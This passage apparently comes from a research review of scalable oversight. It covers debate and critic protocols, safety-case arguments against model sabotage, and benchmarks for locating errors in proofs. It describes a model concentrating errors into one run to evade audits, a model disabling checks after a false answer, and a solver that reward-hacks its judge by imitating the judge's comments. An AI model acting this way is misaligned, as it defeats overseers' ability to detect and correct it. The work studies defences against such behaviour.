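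A model might put its errors where they do the most damage, so for the fourth claim Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible. Safety then depends on how many bad actions the model can take in one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1 percent, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. If errors are independent, about one run in nine million has ten or more. But the average error rate would also be 0.1 percent if the model made no errors in nine runs and took ten bad actions in the tenth. The average alone therefore guarantees only that sabotage succeeds in no more than 10 percent of runs. To show that the risk is closer to one in nine million, the developers need evidence that the model can't concentrate its errors in one run.

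Buhl and colleagues say that the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more broadly for tending to justify a finished system, whereas safety engineers in established industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly avoids this problem because it covers training, workplace design and retraining after deployment. But it covers only one kind of harm in detail, sabotage through false papers, and leaves malicious code and escape from the data centre for separate arguments.

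### One error that can't be undone

The third and fourth claims both fail when a single action can do irreversible harm. Suppose a model makes a million decisions and its only mistake is to permanently delete the company's data and every backup. Its error rate is one in a million, but retraining it on the mistake won't bring the data back. In the formula for low stakes, L is then as large as everything at stake, so the bound doesn't rule out losing all of it.

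*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent that knows nothing about its surroundings makes a choice that leads permanently to either a good place or a bad one, and it can learn where a choice leads only by making it. Some definitions of successful learning compare the agent only with the best it could still do after its past mistakes. By that standard, an agent in Hell is doing perfectly, because nothing it does there makes any difference.

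Penalties also fail if one false answer lets a model disable the checks. The break-even formula assumes that the overseer can still impose the penalty after finding the lie. Once the model has disabled the checks, the chance of detecting anything is zero, so no penalty is large enough to deter the lie.

Buhl and colleagues suggest running debates on several candidate actions before the model carries any of them out. They also hope the worst errors will be the easiest for people to notice, so that most undetected errors would be minor. They are far from confident in either idea.

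Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the average with a product. Each decision's score is the chance that it avoids catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these scores. An agent that scores 99.9 percent on each of 1,000 decisions averages 99.9 percent, but has only a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe every time. The agent can ask a mentor for help a limited number of times. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any such agent either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn by standard methods, the agent can ask less and less often and still do almost as well as the mentor. Under this approach, the overseer helps before the decision, when a catastrophe is still avoidable, whereas a random audit finds the error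 afterwards.

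## Experiments with people and language models

Researchers have mostly tested the parts of this procedure separately. In some experiments, people or models check individual nodes. In many others, a judge reads a debate about a whole answer, and the researchers measure whether the debate helps the judge tell right answers from wrong ones. Very few experiments study how to choose which part of an argument to check.

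### People checking the nodes of a tree

Ought's film-review experiment tested how well people could check single nodes. Trees of subclaims and quotations supported the root claims, about half of which were true. At least four people judged every step, so nobody chose a path. Ought accepted a root claim only if every step in its tree passed.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
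|---|---|---|---|
| The root claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The root claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| A tree with subclaims (4.2 steps on average) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought picked the pass mark for each row after seeing the data, aiming to keep false acceptances rare. At the pass mark that let nine false claims through, the check also rejected 12 of the 24 true ones. The results don't show whether adding subclaims made a real difference. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they thought most claims, including the false ones, were likely to be true. Following a path would not fix these problems, because the overseer would still rely on the same kind of judgment at each node.

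Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used node checks to train GPT-3 at OpenAI to summarise books. The books averaged over 100,000 words, but GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so a program cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. People wrote summaries for some nodes and compared pairs of model summaries for others. By the end of the project, the researchers chose nodes by picking a level of the tree at random and then a node at that level. This tested random checks of single nodes, but nobody followed a path down the tree to find where a bad summary had gone wrong.

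To rate a summary of a whole book without the tree, someone has to read the book, which Wu and colleagues estimate would take more than 50 times as much human time per rating. Comparing two summaries was three times as fast as writing one.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15 percent scored 5, but the average was well below that of human summaries. The model's whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than its work on any separate task in the tree. Wu and colleagues explain that errors from every level end up in the final summary.

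This was possible because the rating rule had raters compare each summary only with the text directly below it. If the summary of one passage left out a murder, a rater higher in the tree would see no mention of it and could give full marks to a summary that also left it out. Only a rater who checked the passage summary against the passage itself could see the omission.

Newer models can handle a book without a decomposition tree. In the tests in *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), models could write up to 128,000 tokens in a single response, about the length of a novel. But a person who wants to check a summary of a book still has to read the book or find a shortcut. Since 2021, much of the work on checking single steps has moved to mathematics, where experts can say exactly which step is wrong. Most experiments with human judges have studied debate.

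### Whether debate helps a judge

In their 2018 test with handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues had two debaters argue about a picture by revealing a few of its pixels to the judge. This helped the judge classify the digits more accurately. It tested only whether debate helps a judge, as did the studies that followed:

- Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people argue for different answers to the reading questions in QuALITY. Debates of one or two turns didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy.
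- Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts*, let the debaters read the passage but hid it from the judge. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, where a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. Human debaters helped, but GPT-4 debaters did not.
- Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers*, also hid the passage and found that debates between language models helped weaker judges. Making the debaters more persuasive increased the benefit.
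- Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added mathematics, code, logic and images. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

Part of the difference comes from hidden information, since a judge who can't see the passage learns something from every accurate quotation. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, so some of the benefit probably came from finding evidence rather than from better reasoning. But finding evidence is also much of the job when checking a branch. An opponent who leads the judge to the invoice for line 299 does much the same thing as a debater who quotes the right sentence.

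In many of these studies, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate under this rule, and that many errors with human consultants happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A model that could choose its own answer would often be right, so using this form of consultancy as the baseline can make debate look more useful than it is.

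#### A critic who knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues avoided both problems by showing the judge the whole task and the proposed answer, without requiring any model to argue for a position it disagreed with. One model proposed a solution, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. They scored the judgements using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

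| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the two pairs that didn't improve, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The judge also did less checking of its own when it had a critic's opinion to summarise. For gpt-oss, the judge checked the solution itself in 67–82 percent of correct verdicts without a critic and in 16–31 percent with one. Five pairs are too few to separate these two causes from each other or from general ability.

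Adding rebuttals to a single critique changed almost no verdicts, which is encouraging for protocols in which the opponent names one faulty step and the judge checks it. But the study scored only the judge's verdict on the whole solution and did not check whether the critic had found the actual fault.

#### Judges who start with the wrong idea

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. About half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among people who read a debate, and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent among those who questioned a single consultant.

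The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Its final accuracy was not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Judges who were at least 85 percent confident after the debate were right more often, 75 percent of the time, but only 28 percent of judges were that confident.

Language models were less consistent as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though this drop could be due to chance, and that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. In an earlier study, however, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), models that imitated particular people reached 78.5 percent accuracy with debate on claims about COVID-19, compared with 70.1 percent for human judges.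 The topic may explain some of this gap, since a model's training data probably includes a lot about COVID-19.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. When they combined the votes of human judges, accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. Panels of Claude Sonnet 4 didn't improve significantly. Three copies reached 53.8 percent and seven reached 56.3 percent. One would expect this if the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

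Letting the copies discuss the case didn't help either. In panels of three, a judge who alone held the correct answer gave it up 25.8 percent of the time, while one who alone held the wrong answer gave it up 17.7 percent of the time. In panels that mixed different models, lone judges gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones.

#### Training with a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used the judge's verdicts as the training reward. One model played both the solver and the critic on competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model was the judge. Trained without a critic, the solver reached a peak accuracy of 72.6 percent and then got worse. It learned to insert text that imitated the judge's comments, and about 90 percent of its answers contained such text by 30 percent of the way through training. With a critic, peak accuracy was 74.7 percent, and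 accuracy stayed high for much longer. A solver trained on the true answers, which the other versions never saw, reached 77.3 percent.

The critic also needed a word limit, because without one it won almost every debate by writing at length. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), accuracy improved, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

Asking the solver to number its steps, without adding a critic, led to a lower peak and a rapid decline, so visible steps alone didn't protect the judge. The judge had to rule on the final answer rather than on a disputed step, so even when the critic exposed a real flaw, the judge still had to work out whether the answer was correct, which is harder than checking one step. The paper acknowledges that this gives up some of the advantage that debate has in theory.

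### Finding the first wrong step

A flawed solution can still reach the right answer. *ProcessBench* (2024) collects 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, in which experts marked the first wrong step, if any. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5 percent of those to elementary problems and 51.8 percent of those in the hardest set contained a faulty step. Anyone who rejects an answer because one step is wrong would reject many correct answers to hard problems.

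In ProcessBench, a model must name the first wrong step in a solution or say that there is none, which is close to the skill an opponent needs to choose a branch. The test became too easy to show how well the best models would check harder work. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions that leading models had written for recent competition problems, and mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. A specialised checking model that scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Weaker models marked nearly every step as correct.

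Later tests use proofs from olympiads, university courses and doctoral exams. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the first error in proofs written by an older model, GPT-4o. Kong and colleagues had experts mark the error that invalidates each proof, which may come after harmless slips.

| Test | Model | Score for detecting an error | Score when the location must also be right |
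|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify, 200 solutions | GPT-5 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| FaithSieve, 350 olympiad proofs | GPT-5.4 | 88.3 | 72.3 |
| FaithSieve, 200 university proofs | GPT-5.4 | 87.0 | 75.0 |
| AdvancedMathBench, invalid proofs only | GPT-5.5 | 73.3 | 55.1 |

The rows use different scales. The FaithSieve figures are plain percentages over valid and invalid proofs together. Hard2Verify averages the success rates on correct and faulty solutions in a way that penalises a gap between them. The AdvancedMathBench figures cover only invalid proofs, and the last column counts a judgement only if the model's reasons were also right. AdvancedMathBench is harder partly because Kong and colleagues removed proofs that were easy to judge.

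In every row, the model detected errors more often than it located them, by 12 to 20 points. The physics debaters who faced obfuscated arguments had the same difficulty, but here nobody had hidden the errors on purpose. However, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) counts the cases in which a model correctly calls a proof wrong but can't locate the error, and reports that the two best Gemini models made very few such mistakes.

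Some models rarely object. On AdvancedMathBench, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4 percent of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9 percent of the invalid ones. An opponent like this would seldom attack a correct argument, but it would also fail to challenge most invalid ones.

#### Splitting the proof into smaller steps

Wang and colleagues got better results by changing how the model searches. Their system, FaithSieve, splits a proof into smaller steps and gives each one a quick suspicion score. It then concentrates on the earliest suspicious step and a few before it, using the proof checker Lean where it can. FaithSieve raised GPT-5.4's score for exact location from 72.3 to 81.4 percent on the olympiad proofs and from 75.0 to 84.5 percent on the university ones. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, improved from 53.7 to 74.0 percent on the olympiad proofs, slightly better than GPT-5.4 without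 the system.

The small steps were essential. When Wang and colleagues had the system judge the original, larger steps and kept the rest of it the same, GPT-5.4 scored 60.9 percent, worse than when it simply read the whole proof. A translation into Lean can also differ in meaning from the original proof, and accepting looser translations lowered the score to 70.9 percent.

FaithSieve tests checking single nodes and also includes a form of path selection, since a model decides where to use the resource-intensive checks. But the model scores every step before choosing, and Wang and colleagues didn't compare its choices with random ones. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) instead describes a system that checks every step separately and rechecks any step it has marked as flawed, to avoid rejecting a sound proof over a minor objection.

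#### What the scores suggest about an opponent

Solutions in Hard2Verify average about nine steps, so identifying the first wrong step is roughly like choosing the right branch out of nine, where a random guess would succeed 11 percent of the time. A tree with nine branches at each of three levels has 729 leaves. An opponent that chose correctly 55 to 85 percent of the time at each level, about the range of the GPT models' location scores, would get all three choices right 17 to 61 percent of the time.

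This is only a rough guide, and several differences make the true figure hard to predict:

- The models that wrote these solutions were trying to get them right. A dishonest debater would put its error where the opponent was likely to miss it.
- In the tests, the model reads every step before answering. In a debate, the opponent must choose a branch when it has seen only the top few claims, although it can work out its own answers and compare them.
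- The tests usually require the first wrong step. *LSR-Ben* (2026), which extends this kind of test to physics, chemistry, biology, computer science and logic, explains that it is hard to say whether a step is itself wrong when it relies on an earlier mistake. An opponent in a tree can choose any false subclaim, because each one leads down to a fault.
- The opponent also has to convince the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a critic learned to classify solutions accurately when the true answers supplied its reward. It improved only slowly when the reward depended on persuading the judge of the truth.

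Developers have also released stronger models since these tests, so current models probably do better. Mathematics may be an unusually favourable subject because experts can usually agree on which step is wrong, whereas Ought's judges often couldn't agree about a sentence in a film review.

### Random, opponent-chosen and full checking at equal cost

When arguments are stable, the protocol by Li and colleagues should save a lot of checking, as in the drug example, where 47 random paths were enough for a tree with 90,000 leaves. An experiment could test this by giving human judges the same trees and the same number of checks. Some judges would follow random paths, some would follow an opponent's choices, and some would check as much of the whole tree as the limit allowed. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

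Two studies account for computation in other ways. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues replaced the critic with a second independent consultant to use about as much computing power as debate. This didn't close the gap with debate, which suggests that the critic's disagreement mattered more than the extra computation. *NCV* (2025) has a model check each node of a ProcessBench solution three times, with answers of at most four tokens, and compares the accuracy and computation with those of reading the whole solution. Neither study compares ways of choosing a branch.

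The Hard2Verify figures allow a crude estimate of how much a model could help an expert choose which step to check. Dividing 500 hours by 1,860 steps gives about 16 minutes of expert time per step, including reviews, or two and a half hours for a nine-step solution. If the expert could check only one step of a faulty nine-step solution, a random choice would land on the first error about 11 percent of the time. GPT-5's published averages imply that it names that step in either 63 or 79 percent of faulty solutions, though they don't show which. Its choice would be at least five times as likely as a random one to be the first error. This estimate leaves out the cost of running GPT-5, and it comes from accidental errors in solutions that were single chains of steps, not trees.

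Ought's published data could supply part of the comparison for actual trees. Because people judged every step, an analyst could pick random paths afterwards and see how many verdicts change. Since one failed step is enough to reject a tree, an opponent who always found the weakest step would produce the same verdicts as the full check. A path in these trees has two steps, one from the quotations to a subclaim and one from the subclaims to the root. The full trees have 4.2 steps on average, so checking one path would save only about half the work. Measuring a larger saving would require deeper trees and opponents who choose their path before anyone has judged the steps.
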